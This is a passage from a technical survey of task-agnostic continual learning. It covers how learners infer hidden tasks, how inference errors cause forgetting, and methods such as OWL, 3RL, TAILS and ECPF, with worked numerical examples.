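Yoon then kept the bank of stored adapters fixed and varied only the rule for choosing which parts of the network to activate. The learner needed no extra batches when it restored the previously active parts along with the adapters, 1.8 with the trained controller, 9.9 with round-robin and 14.0 when it chose the parts with the largest gradients. Yoon concludes that memory matters more than a learned rule. That seems right, but the stored adapters were almost useless under some rules, presumably because the learner restored them and then activated different parts of the network than before.

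Another test varied the number of tasks between two appearances of the same task, and its results are hard to reconcile with these. No method recovered within 15 batches after one or three other tasks. After five or seven, Yoon's method took 10.3 batches on average, and the other methods still failed. If 10.3 is also an average over three runs, one run may have recovered after a single batch while the other two reached the 15-batch limit.

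Yoon also proves that when $T$ tasks repeat over $M$ cycles, a learner with the bank gains at least $T(M-1)\Delta$ over one without memory, where $\Delta$ is the saving from one return. The proof assumes that the summary vectors identify every task with certainty, and the experiments measure how fast the learner recovers, so neither shows how often it finds the right adapter.

The saving also depends on how much there is to relearn. With a stronger frozen network, the bank still cut recovery from 13.3 batches to 4.8, but accuracy when a task returned was already about 80% under every rule, close to the 78% to 84% the network reached on individual tasks.

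## Inferring the task from labels, rewards and recent history

A robot starts every run at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and the reward is at the end of either the left arm or the right. The maze looks the same in both cases, so the two tasks have identical inputs but conflicting rules, like the two wardens' alarms. No test of the inputs can tell such tasks apart. The robot has to rely on what happened on earlier runs, or try an arm and see whether the reward is there.

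How much one attempt reveals depends on the feedback. A label gives the right answer whatever the learner answered, while a reward shows only whether its choice was good. With two arms this makes no difference, because an empty left arm means the goal is on the right. With four possible places, a label would still reveal the goal at once, but a robot searching them one by one would make 1.5 wrong tries on average.

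### Measuring how fast a learner remembers

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning* (He, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that sees the correct answer after giving its own. The correct answer is $y = f(x, c)$, where $x$ is the input and $c$ is the hidden task. When two tasks conflict, a learner that ignores $c$ must forget one of them.

They therefore split the learner into two parts. The "what" part turns recent labelled examples into a representation of the current task, and the "how" part turns that representation into a model that maps inputs to outputs. In the maze, the "what" part would infer from the last run that the goal is on the left, and the "how" part would supply the route.

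The split also changes what is worth measuring. Accuracy straight after a switch is a poor measure of what the learner remembers, as it was with the yes-or-no questions about digits. He and colleagues instead measure how quickly a learner recovers a task once it has some evidence.

In one version of the method, the "what" part starts from a shared set of weights and takes five gradient steps on the previous batch of labelled data. Training adjusts the shared weights so that these few steps are enough to adapt them to any of the tasks. Because the shared weights are trained on one task at a time, this training can also cause forgetting. To limit this, the learner tracks how uncertain it is about each weight and makes the smallest changes to the weights it is most certain about.

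The main test used handwritten digits with the labels shuffled differently in each of five tasks. After training, every learner received one labelled batch from a task and took five gradient steps on it. Learners trained the ordinary way still scored at chance on the earlier tasks, while those with a "what" part recalled them. When the tasks returned for ten batches each, these learners were almost perfect from the second batch on. They failed on the first batch because their evidence still came from the previous task.

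Two random shufflings agree on one digit in ten on average, so a learner that applies the old labels should score about 10% on that first batch. Even if it recalls the new labels perfectly afterwards, its average over ten batches cannot be much above 91%. If each task lasted 1,000 batches, as in training, the same mistake would lower its average by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Each batch in the experiment contains 128 labelled images, far more than the learner needs to tell five sets of labels apart. The results show that a small adjustment can restore an old rule, but not how well the method works when evidence is scarce or misleading.

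### Reusing the parts that tasks share

In the maze, the robot drives to the junction, turns, and drives to the end of an arm, and only the turn depends on where the goal is. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, build a learner around such shared stages. In one of their tasks, a network sees a direction, remembers it through a delay and then responds towards it. Another task has the same stages up to the response, which must be in the opposite direction.

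Their "what" system is a probabilistic model that estimates which stage is under way and adds a new stage when none of the known ones fits. Their "how" system is a recurrent network with separate weights for every stage. At time $t$, its recurrent weights are the blend

$$W_t = \sum_z p_t(z)\, U_z V_z^\top,$$

where $p_t(z)$ is the estimated probability of stage $z$ and $U_z V_z^\top$ is a low-rank matrix that belongs to that stage. A new task can use the matrices of any stages it shares with old ones.

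The two systems have more evidence in training than at test time. In training, the "what" system receives the correct outputs as well as the inputs, and it can use the whole trial while it learns a task's structure. At test time it has only the inputs received so far. These are identical for the two kinds of response, so the model can tell the responses apart only because Shan and colleagues supply the task's identity both in training and at test time. The model therefore infers the stage within a known task, not the task itself.

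Shan and colleagues trained their model on three related tasks, then froze its recurrent network and let only the "what" system learn a fourth task, a new combination of familiar stages. Accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials, while three other methods that retrained the whole network had reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

The "what" system also merges stages that have the same inputs and outputs, such as waiting for a signal and holding a direction in memory. Shan and colleagues propose feeding the recurrent network's errors back to the "what" system, since a large error in a familiar stage would suggest that two different stages look alike.

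### Agents that carry the evidence with them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a common setup in which a hidden task stays fixed over several episodes, and the agent returns to the start after each episode but keeps its memory. In a maze, a recurrent agent can then search for the goal in the first episode and go straight to it in the second, with no change to its weights.

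Such an agent needs no modules or task labels, because its hidden state carries the evidence about the current task. It also doesn't have to infer everything about its surroundings. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one approach that represents only the factors relevant to the states the agent will pass through.

In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) combined a recurrent network with replay in a method called 3RL. The network reads the recent states, actions and rewards, and its hidden state becomes an extra input to the parts that choose actions and predict rewards. They tested 3RL on sequences of 10 and 20 simulated robot-arm tasks. It beat every other continual learning method in the comparison, including those given the true task identity. On the longer sequence, it also matched a version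 of itself trained on all the tasks at once. Giving the recurrent network the task identity as well did not improve 3RL's performance.

This is a serious challenge to separate tools for task inference, which would have no accuracy left to recover.

These results may not generalise, however. The robot-arm tasks all combine reaching, grasping, placing and pushing, so a general skill helps with many of them. No task returned in the training stream, although replayed data from old tasks could make up as much as 80% of a batch. In a separate set of artificial problems, Caccia and colleagues found an advantage for 3RL when they averaged over many training settings. They saw no clear pattern among the best-tuned runs, and good settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

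It is also unclear whether task inference explains the success. The hidden state kept changing throughout an episode, which suggests that it tracked more than the task's identity. Caccia and colleagues think the recurrent network helps mainly by reducing conflict between the weight changes produced by different examples. On the robot tasks, less conflict was correlated with more success (−0.75), but that doesn't show which caused which.

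*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for 3RL. A simulated two-legged robot had to run under four conditions, including one with a faulty joint and one with wind. 3RL stopped improving once it had a compromise policy (a rule for choosing actions) that worked fairly well in all four. The paper's method, SWOKS, detects changes of task and trains a separate policy for each task, which made it more robust to conflicts between tasks. The conditions changed every 40,000 steps, while the robot-arm tasks had lasted at least 500,000, so 3RL's recurrent network may have had too little time to learn to use its history.

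### Trying stored policies

A robot that has stored one policy for the left goal and one for the right can find out which it needs by using them. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, do this with a method called OWL. It has a shared network with a separate output layer, or head, for each task. OWL knows the task during training but not at test time, when it treats the choice of head as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. At each step, it does the following:

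1. It draws a head at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. It takes the action that this head recommends and observes the reward.
3. It compares the outcome with what the head had predicted.
4. It adjusts the head's score according to the error, with a larger adjustment if the head was unlikely to be drawn.

If the left arm is empty, the left-goal head has made a large error, so the robot becomes more likely to use the other head. Kessler and colleagues also tried using whichever head predicted the most reward. This failed because both heads predict a reward at the start of the maze, and the left-goal head does so just as confidently when the goal is on the right. The entropy rule for classifiers has the same weakness.

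The clearest demonstration uses a pendulum, with one task rewarding the network for holding it at +90° and the other at −90°. A single network with replay learned to hold it at 0°, which is wrong for both. OWL did almost as well with the bandit as when it was told the task. The next table gives scores, out of a maximum of 1, on two sets of five small mazes.

| Method | Five mazes with one wall | Three with one wall, two with a locked door |
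|---|---|---|
| One network with replay | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, task given | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, bandit | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without protection against forgetting, task given | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| OWL without protection against forgetting, bandit | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Having to find the right head lowered performance by 0.26 on one set of mazes and did not lower it on the other. Without protection against forgetting, the bandit did slightly better than an agent that was told the task, probably because the right head was damaged and switching to another sometimes got the agent unstuck. Drawing heads at random also worked well. The bandit beat random choice on the one-wall mazes with a p-value of 0.06, which Kessler and colleagues call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the difference on the other set was not significant. There is therefore little evidence that the bandit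 identified the task in the mazes. Part of the benefit may come from having several different policies to switch between.

Dick and colleagues argue that trial and error is unavoidable when only the reward changes. If the goal may be in any of four corners, the agent can do no better than visit them. Recognising tasks by comparing new data with old is also difficult because the agent's own behaviour shapes the data. Records of a robot turning left will not match records of it turning right, even if the goal is in the same place. SWOKS therefore runs each stored policy again before comparing the results with that policy's records. In a test with four tasks that differed only in their rewards, each presented twice, it appeared to learn them all. However, when Dick and colleagues raised its tolerance for differences from 1.1 to 1.4, SWOKS wrongly matched the other three tasks to the first.

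#### Combining rewards with other evidence

When the physics changes but the goal doesn't, the agent's movements provide evidence of the current task before any reward arrives. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart under three combinations of gravity and pole size. The agent stores several policies for each kind of physics it detects. In the test, the three conditions returned without warning, mixed with two new ones.

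They compared three ways of choosing among the stored policies. The agent succeeded in 83.2% of test episodes when it combined evidence from its movements with the rewards it received. It succeeded in 59.2% when it recognised the physics and used the policy ranked highest for those physics, and in 53.8% when it always used the policy ranked highest overall. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

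Recognising the physics was therefore not enough, partly because the stored rankings were unreliable. In 37 of 90 test phases with familiar physics, the agent that used rewards settled mostly on a different policy for the same physics. In those phases it succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the agent that trusted the ranking. An agent can therefore use rewards to correct a poor choice of policy even when it has identified the task correctly.

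### How people relearn a force

People face the same problem when they pick up a cup without knowing how full it is. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that people keep a separate memory for each context and weight the memories by how probable each context seems:

$$\text{prepared force} = \sum_j P(\text{context } j) \times \text{force remembered for context } j.$$

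Suppose someone remembers a push of +1 in one context and −1 in another. If both contexts seem equally likely, the person prepares for no push. If the probability of the first rises to 80%, the person prepares for a push of 0.6, although neither memory has changed. Heald and colleagues call this kind of change apparent learning, as opposed to proper learning, which changes the memories.

Apparent learning would explain why people usually adapt to a force faster the second time they meet it, an effect called savings. The memory already exists and its context now seems more likely, so people need less evidence to bring the old response back. Heald and colleagues simulated an earlier savings experiment with settings fitted to their own 40 participants, and the model reproduced the faster relearning without a faster rate of proper learning. He and colleagues set out to measure a similar effect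 in networks.

The model also accounts for old behaviour that returns without retraining. Participants reached for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand sideways. After 125 trials with a push in one direction, they had 15 with the opposite push, which brought their responses back near their initial level. The handle then moved in a channel that prevented sideways errors, so they got no more evidence about which push to expect. Their response to the original push returned temporarily. In the model, this happens because the original push had been far more common, so its context soon becomes probable again, and its memory has not yet faded.

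A second group felt the original push again on two early trials of the channel phase. Their old response came back strongly and lasted to the end of the experiment. An older model, in which a fast and a slow process learn side by side without contexts, predicts that this response would fade quickly. The context model fitted better for six of the eight people in each group. The groups were small, but the lasting response is hard to explain as ordinary relearning from two trials.

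People seem to update more than one memory when the evidence is mixed. In another experiment with 24 participants, Heald and colleagues paired each push with a visual cue, then sometimes made the two conflict. People updated the memory for a context most when both the cue and the push matched it, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when only one did. This spreads the effect of a wrong guess over several memories.

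Other models support parts of this account. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* reproduces savings and the return of old behaviour with a simplified version of it, in which people sometimes combine evidence over many trials. *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* adds that outcomes are most useful when cues overlap or come well before the choice. In the maze, a light at the entrance might show where the goal is but be out of sight at the junction, so the results of earlier turns could help to distinguish the two tasks.

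### Errors made while evidence accumulates

All these methods make mistakes after a task switch, because they detect the switch from feedback on actions or answers chosen for the previous task. How long the mistakes continue depends on how reliable the feedback is and how sure the learner was before the switch.

Suppose the goal arm contains a reward on 80% of runs and the other arm on 20%. The robot is 95% sure that the goal is on the left, and it finds the left arm empty. Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 83%. A second empty run lowers it to 54%, and a third to 23%, so the robot switches arms after three empty runs in a row. A rewarded run in the left arm cancels one empty run. The table shows how well the robot does if it switches once empty runs outnumber rewarded ones by a given margin, assuming that the goal moves at most once.

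| Margin before switching | Average runs in the wrong arm after the goal moves | Chance of leaving a goal that never moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 0.1% |

The robot loses 0.6 rewards on average for each run in the wrong arm, so with a margin of three, it loses about three rewards each time the goal moves. That is little out of the roughly 800 rewards it could expect if the goal stays put for 1,000 runs, but more than a third of the eight it could expect if the goal moves every ten runs. A robot that knew the goal moved so often would start out less sure and switch sooner, but it would also leave the right arm by mistake more often.

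An agent can sometimes gather evidence about the task separately from performing it. For a simulated running robot, Vicco Zarate and Vicco reset the simulation after every episode and play a fixed sequence of 64 actions to see how the body responds. In a benchmark with three kinds of physics, this probe detected every change after a single episode and met all their criteria in 29 of 30 runs. A detector that relied on the robot's ordinary movements never met them all. The probe takes up 6.4% of an episode's steps whether or not anything has changed, and it requires an environment that the agent can reset. It would not help in the T-maze, where the agent can only gather evidence by entering an arm, which may be the wrong one.

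## How inference errors turn into interference and forgetting

A robot that enters the wrong arm of the maze loses a reward, but its policies for reaching both goals are unchanged. The error does lasting harm when the robot also trains on that experience and changes the wrong policy. The table traces the effects of four kinds of error for the forest camera.

| Error | Camera example | Direct result | Stored knowledge |
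|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | A foggy July picture goes to the winter module | Probably a wrong answer | Intact |
| False match | The first snowy pictures train the summer module | The summer module drifts towards winter | Partly overwritten |
| False new task | The second summer gets its own module | Two summer modules, each with half the data | Intact but divided |
| Outdated key or selector | Summer pictures no longer lead to the summer module | Retrieval errors on a whole task | Intact but out of reach |

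Assignment errors are either false matches or false new tasks, and only false matches destroy learned information. When Tu and colleagues replaced wrongly retrieved prompts with the right ones, accuracy on the affected pictures rose by 27 points, so the right prompts still contained the information learned in training.

Retrieval errors can still do a lot of harm. *CE4L* (2026) presents a system that learns from first-person and third-person views and trains an adapter for each task. Adding the adapters but choosing among them at random often made performance worse, although no adapter had overwritten another. The system's own selector brought performance close to that of a task oracle on most measures.

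*Latent-LoRA* (2026) argues that once all adapters are frozen, performance on old tasks can drop in only two ways: the selector gives some probability to a wrong adapter, or the adapters interfere with one another when the learner blends them. This holds only if no other shared part of the model is still training. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) points out that later tasks can also change a shared classifier.

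### How wrong updates overwrite a module

Suppose the summer module stores a single number. Its correct value for summer is 0, and the value for winter is 1. Each update moves the stored number 10% of the way towards the value in the current data. If the learner mistakes winter for summer and makes ten wrong updates in a row, the module ends at

$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65.$$

Ten correct updates then bring it back only to $0.65 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.23$. It takes 25 correct updates to get within 0.05 of the right value, so the damage lasts longer than the mistake. The order also matters, because if the ten correct updates had come first, they would have changed nothing and the module would have ended at 0.65.

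If 20% of the updates are wrong throughout training, the module never fully recovers. Its number settles at 0.2 on average, where the wrong updates push it up as much as the correct ones pull it down. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuation around 0.2 but don't move the average.

A damaged module is also assigned more data from the wrong task. Suppose the winter module stores 1, the summer module stores 0, and the learner assigns each batch to the module with the nearer value. The boundary is then the midpoint, 0.5. If winter batches vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, 2.3% of them go to the summer module. Once the summer module has moved to 0.65, the boundary is at about 0.83, and 24% of winter batches are misassigned. Each of these batches moves the summer module's value closer to 1, which raises the boundary again.

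If summer and winter batches alternated, the summer module would recover, because it would still receive nearly every summer batch. During a long winter, no summer batches arrive to correct it. Even an undamaged summer module then drifts, slowly at first, and reaches about 0.6 after roughly 300 winter batches. Eventually the two modules settle near 0.8 and 1.2 and split the winter batches between them, leaving no module that stores summer. This loss goes undetected until summer batches return in June.

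Mistaking a recurring task for a new one does a different kind of harm, because it splits the training between two modules. Ten correct updates would move a single module 65% of the way to the right value, but if the learner divides them equally between two modules, each moves only 41% of the way. The two modules can also come to disagree. For example, when the wardens correct a label, the correction may reach only one of the two summer modules, and the other continues to give the old answer.

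#### Overwritten prompts and confused keys

Prompt methods have to balance two kinds of error. *PROL* (Ma'sum, Pratama and colleagues, 2025) explains that prompts in a shared pool can be overwritten, while using separate prompts can lead a method to confuse the keys used to select them.

On streams in which the learner saw every image only once, DualPrompt, which uses separate prompts, forgot 1.9 to 3.6 points less than L2P, which uses a shared pool, on all four datasets. Its final accuracy was higher on three of them but 3.9 points lower on the fourth, a set of bird species, so less forgetting does not guarantee higher final accuracy. The forgetting scores also don't show how much of the loss came from overwriting prompts and how much from retrieving the wrong ones.

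### Intact modules that the learner can no longer find

A key works only as long as the encoder represents pictures as it did when the learner made the key. Suppose each picture's representation is a direction in a plane, with the summer key at 0° and the winter key at 60°. The learner uses the summer module for pictures below 30°. If further training of the encoder moves the summer pictures from 0° to 40°, they are 20° from the winter key and 40° from their own, so the learner sends all of them to the winter module, even though the summer module has not changed.

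This is key drift. A learner that kept a few summer pictures could re-encode them to compute a new key, but that may not be enough, because a module that works on the encoder's output was also trained on the old representation. Freezing the encoder avoids both problems.

The selector can still change when the encoder is frozen, as in the chest X-ray classifier by Kavitha and colleagues. Its matching rate of about 65% depends on replaying features from earlier X-rays to the selector. With only a stored summary vector for each dataset, the rates on the two datasets averaged 13.1%.

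Forgetting alone cannot explain an average as low as 13.1%. A selector that had completely forgotten the first dataset and sent every X-ray to the second adapter would still average 50%, so this one must have sent most X-rays from both datasets to the wrong adapter. The training procedure may be partly responsible. During training, the selector receives each X-ray only after that X-ray's own adapter has processed it, so it can learn to recognise the adapter instead of the X-ray. At test time it has to compare versions of the same X-ray from both adapters, and each version may look typical of the adapter that produced it. This might also explain why the matching rate stays modest with replay.

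The selector can start choosing the wrong adapters for old pictures even if the encoder is frozen and the selector has no network to train. ContLoRA, proposed by Heidari and colleagues, describes each class by a Gaussian in the frozen encoder's features and selects the adapters whose tasks make the picture most probable. All the Gaussians share one covariance, which ContLoRA re-estimates after every task. The probability of a summer picture under the summer task therefore changes after training on winter pictures. Each new task also adds an alternative, so a picture that once fitted summer best may later fit autumn better.

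Heidari and colleagues prove a limit on how often this selection fails. For a picture from task $i$,

$$P(\text{wrong task}) \le \sum_{j \ne i} \text{OVL}(\hat p_i, \hat p_j) + \delta_i.$$

OVL is the overlap between two fitted densities, or 1 minus their total variation distance, and $\delta_i$ measures how badly the fitted model misjudges real pictures from the task. If each pair of tasks overlaps by 2%, the sum is 8% with five tasks and 38% with twenty. The true error rate can be much lower, because the bound may count the same pictures in several overlaps. The bound also applies only to the choice of task, and a wrong choice does not always produce a wrong answer.

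### Lost access and lost knowledge

A fall in accuracy on an old task can mean that the learner has lost what it knew or that it no longer finds it. Supplying the true task separates the two. Let $g_0$ be accuracy with the task given just after training on it, and $g_1$ the same accuracy at the end of the stream. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the accuracies when the learner has to infer the task. Then

$$u_0 - u_1 = (g_0 - g_1) + \left[(g_1 - u_1) - (g_0 - u_0)\right].$$

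The first term on the right is lost knowledge. The term in square brackets is lost access, which is the increase in error from having to infer the task.

Suppose the camera's classifier scores 90% on summer pictures in September when it is told the season and 88% when it has to infer it. By March, the scores are 85% and 65%. Accuracy with the season inferred has therefore fallen by 23 points. Five of those are lost knowledge, because accuracy also fell by 5 points when the season was given. The other 18 are lost access to knowledge the classifier still has. Protecting the summer module better could recover at most the 5 points of lost knowledge.

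Both patterns occur in real systems. The photograph classifier by Henning and colleagues showed almost no forgetting when it was given the task, whereas most of DualPrompt's forgetting remained even when it was given the right prompts.

This test assumes that someone knows which module belongs to the task. After assignment errors, the module labelled "summer" may have learned mostly winter pictures, while a duplicate has learned the summer ones. A safer test runs every stored module on summer pictures and counts the knowledge as lost only if none does well.

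When all tasks share one set of weights, there may be no module to hand over, but one can instead measure how quickly the learner relearns the task. In the single-number example, the task counts as relearned once the learner is within 0.05 of the right value.

| State of the summer module | Stored value | Correct updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged, then partly repaired | 0.23 | 15 |
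| Just overwritten by ten wrong updates | 0.65 | 25 |
| Trained only on winter | 1 | 29 |

The overwritten module needs only four fewer updates to learn summer than a module never trained on it. If the module were intact and only its key were bad, it would need no updates once the learner found it.

Researchers have to compare relearning speed with the speed of learning a new task of similar difficulty, because a network that has seen many tasks may learn any task faster if its general features have improved. Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the task's weights survived in a usable form, since they may only be a good starting point.

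### What TAILS reveals about the cost of inference

In *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods with and without an oracle that supplies the true task. With the oracle, accuracy stayed nearly flat as tasks accumulated. Without it, the share of images assigned to the right task fell sharply, and in the later tasks this share nearly equaled overall accuracy. They conclude that the methods have learned each task well and that inferring the task is now the main obstacle.

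The flat line is good evidence that the methods lose little knowledge within each task, but it doesn't show that a better selector would close the whole gap. Part of the gap exists because a task oracle usually also limits the possible answers to that task's classes, which makes the question easier. With 40 tasks of five classes each, random guessing scores 20% throughout with such an oracle, while without it the score falls from 20% to 0.5% as tasks are added.

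The small gap between task accuracy and overall accuracy needs even more careful interpretation, because Xu and colleagues compute task accuracy from the predicted class. If the classifier calls a fox a hare, they check whether "hare" belongs to the same task as "fox". Every correct class prediction therefore also counts as a correct task prediction, and the gap is the share of pictures given a wrong class from the right task.

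The share of errors that stay within the right task has to be small when there are many tasks, whatever causes the errors. With 40 tasks of five classes each, only 4 of the 199 wrong classes belong to the right task. If errors fell evenly on all wrong classes, just 2% would stay within the task, compared with 44% after the second task. Task accuracy and overall accuracy therefore converge as tasks accumulate, even if the learner never infers a task.

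The next table shows this comparison for TUNA, a strong method that combines task-specific adapters with a universal one. The last column gives the expected difference if errors were spread evenly across all wrong classes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Final accuracy | Task accuracy | Difference | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 10 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
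| ImageNet-R | 40 | 75.3% | 75.7% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| VTAB | 5 | 91.8% | 98.3% | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |

On ImageNet-R, the small difference is about what we would expect by chance, so we can learn almost nothing from it about task inference. On the cars and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard to classify, TUNA confused classes from the same task less often than chance would predict. This supports Xu and colleagues, since it suggests that classes are easier to separate if the learner trained on them together. The opposite happened on VTAB, which covers very different kinds of image. TUNA almost always found the right task there, and most of its errors were between classes from the same task.

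The task accuracy in this table is also not comparable with the matching rates of prompt methods. Dang and colleagues checked which key the learner retrieved, regardless of its answer, so their matching rates could fall far below accuracy. Xu and colleagues defined task accuracy in a way that means it can never be below overall accuracy.

#### Soft recall across tasks

To reduce errors between tasks, Xu and colleagues add a small network called TAILS between the encoder and the classifier. It doesn't choose a module but corrects the picture's features, using a weighted mixture of what the learner stored from every task:

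1. After each task, the learner stores the average features of every class and the features of about 20 pictures per class. These "anchors" never change.
2. TAILS compresses the current picture's features into a query $\mathbf{q}$ of 64 numbers. It compresses the anchors in the same way and summarises each task's anchors in five vectors, $\mathbf{z}_{i,1}$ to $\mathbf{z}_{i,5}$.
3. It gives each task $i$ a weight $\pi_i$ according to how similar the query is to the centre of the task's five vectors, and each vector within the task a weight $\rho_{i,k}$.
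4. It computes the mixture, which Xu and colleagues call latent recall:

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_i \pi_i(\mathbf{q}) \sum_k \rho_{i,k}(\mathbf{q})\, \mathbf{z}_{i,k}.$$

5. It uses $\mathbf{r}$ to adjust the picture's features, and the original classifier labels the result.

The mixture is very soft because similarities lie between −1 and 1 and the formula for the weights does not sharpen them. With 40 tasks, if the query matches one task perfectly and has zero similarity to the rest, that task gets a weight of only 6.5%. Unlike in ordinary lookup, a poor match therefore can't exclude the right task, but even a perfect match gives it little influence.

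Adding TAILS improved all six methods that Xu and colleagues tried, on all four benchmarks. To see how much of the improvement came from the recall, they also trained an ordinary small network on the same stored features. The table compares adding TAILS with adding this network on four methods. SimpleCIL assigns each picture to the class whose average features are most similar to its own, MOS retrieves task-specific adapters, and CL-LoRA combines shared and task-specific low-rank updates.

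| Method | Cars: alone | With ordinary network | With TAILS | ImageNet-R: alone | With ordinary network | With TAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 37.7% | 58.8% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| MOS | 70.7% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| TUNA | 76.6% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 75.3% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| CL-LoRA | 64.4% | 65.9% | 69.4% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

SimpleCIL, the simplest method, gains the most, and most of that gain comes from training on stored features, a form of replay. The recall helps in every case, but for TUNA it adds less than one point, about the standard deviation between runs. On ImageNet-A, removing the part of the training that teaches TAILS to identify the task lowered the score by 0.7 points with SimpleCIL and 0.4 with TUNA, so better task inference seems to be a minor part of the benefit.

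TAILS increased TUNA's time per image by only about 5% on ImageNet-A and its extra storage by only 3.2% on ImageNet-R. But the learner has to keep features from old images, which some privacy rules may forbid.

### Preventing and undoing wrong updates

A learner can protect a module by copying it and training only the copy. If the copy then receives ten wrong updates, it moves to 0.65 while the original stays at 0. However, copying increases the number of modules, and if the assignment was right, the original lacks the improvement until the learner replaces it with the copy.

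Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, combine copying with several other safeguards in a method called ECPF. It works with a detector that first gives a warning and then either confirms a change or withdraws the warning:

1. During a warning, ECPF stops training and puts the incoming labelled examples in a buffer.
2. If the detector confirms a change, ECPF tests all its stored classifiers on the buffer and copies the most accurate one.
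3. It also trains a new classifier on the buffer.
4. It then trains the copy and the new classifier side by side, and answers with whichever has been more accurate since the change.
5. At the next change, it stores the better of the two.

If ECPF copies the wrong classifier, the new classifier soon outperforms the copy, and the original remains available. Its predecessor, CPF, trained the original directly and used a short buffer to choose between an old and a new classifier. Anderson and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial streams with 400 changes among three to five recurring tasks. The table shows their accuracy with a detector that signalled each change promptly and with an oversensitive one that signalled 618 to 1,607 changes.

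| Stream | CPF: accurate signals | CPF: many false alarms | ECPF: accurate signals | ECPF: many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | 83.2% | 70.7% | 87.7% | 79.2% |
| CIRCLES | 95.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| LED | 71.7% | 61.1% | 73.1% | 71.4% |
| RandomRBF | 79.2% | 75.2% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| STAGGER | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On LED, the false alarms lowered CPF's accuracy by 10.6 points and ECPF's by only 1.7. ECPF also lost less accuracy on three of the other streams, but on RandomRBF it lost more, and most of its advantage disappeared. ECPF introduced both copying and side-by-side training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. With a standard detector, ECPF took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as CPF. It used less memory on two streams and more on two others.

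Adaptive random forest, which keeps no classifiers for returning tasks, was usually the most accurate method on eight real datasets. ECPF's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of adaptive random forest's on all eight, and it was much faster. Anderson and colleagues note that these datasets did not reliably contain recurring tasks, so there was less to gain from reusing classifiers.

#### Waiting for more evidence

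Pausing during a warning keeps doubtful data out of every module. In the two-season example, the learner sends 2.3% of single winter batches to the summer module. If it waits for four batches and assigns them together by their average, it misassigns about one group in 32,000, provided the batches are independent and from the same season. While it waits, the learner has to store the batches and answer with a module that may already be out of date.

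ECPF also loses data when the detector withdraws a warning, because it empties the buffer without training on it. An oversensitive detector can therefore waste a good deal of labelled data, even if it never confirms a false change.

#### Merging modules

Merging can undo a false new task. After each change, ECPF compares every pair of stored classifiers on the buffered examples. If the two are either both right or both wrong on at least 95% of the examples, ECPF keeps the more accurate one and deletes the other. A lower threshold saves memory but can merge classifiers for different tasks, and Anderson and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on two of the five streams.

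When there are more than two classes, the comparison counts two wrong classifiers as agreeing even if one answers "hare" and the other "lynx". The buffers also come from times when the task may just have changed, which is when old classifiers are most likely to be wrong at the same time. A safer test would compare the classifiers' answers.

A learner can also merge an old and an updated module by averaging them. *CRAFT* (2026) does this when a new task joins a module that already holds others, which is the only point at which its stored tasks can suffer forgetting. The new version gets the weight

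$$w = \frac{h}{h + k},$$

where $k$ measures how far training on the new task has moved the module's outputs from a saved reference, and $h$ is a constant. In the single-number example, if $k$ is three times $h$, merging the old value of 0 with the updated value of 0.65 gives 0.16. This limits the damage from a false match, but it also slows down a change that the module really needs. In CRAFT's own tests, later training improved earlier tasks by 2.4 points on average, so sharing a module can help when the tasks suit each other.

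#### Going back to a saved version

The learner can repair the error if it saves a backup before an uncertain stretch of training. Afterward, it tests the other stored modules on the same data. If one of them would clearly have done better, the learner restores the backup and trains the better module on that data instead. In the example, this returns the summer module to exactly 0, while ten correct updates would bring it only to 0.23.

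To repair a wrong choice, the learner needs memory for the backup and the data, and time to run modules that are not in use. The repair can't undo answers the learner has already given. If the test wrongly triggers a repair, the learner loses good training, so a repair should require stronger evidence than the original choice. FiCSUM's second comparison, made 75 examples after a change, is a limited repair of this kind.

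Some modules can be repaired without a backup because they store sums instead of the result of many small updates. Suppose the summer module averages 100 summer values, all 0. Ten wrong values of 1 raise the average only to 0.09, and subtracting them later restores the average exactly. However, such an average follows a real change just as slowly.

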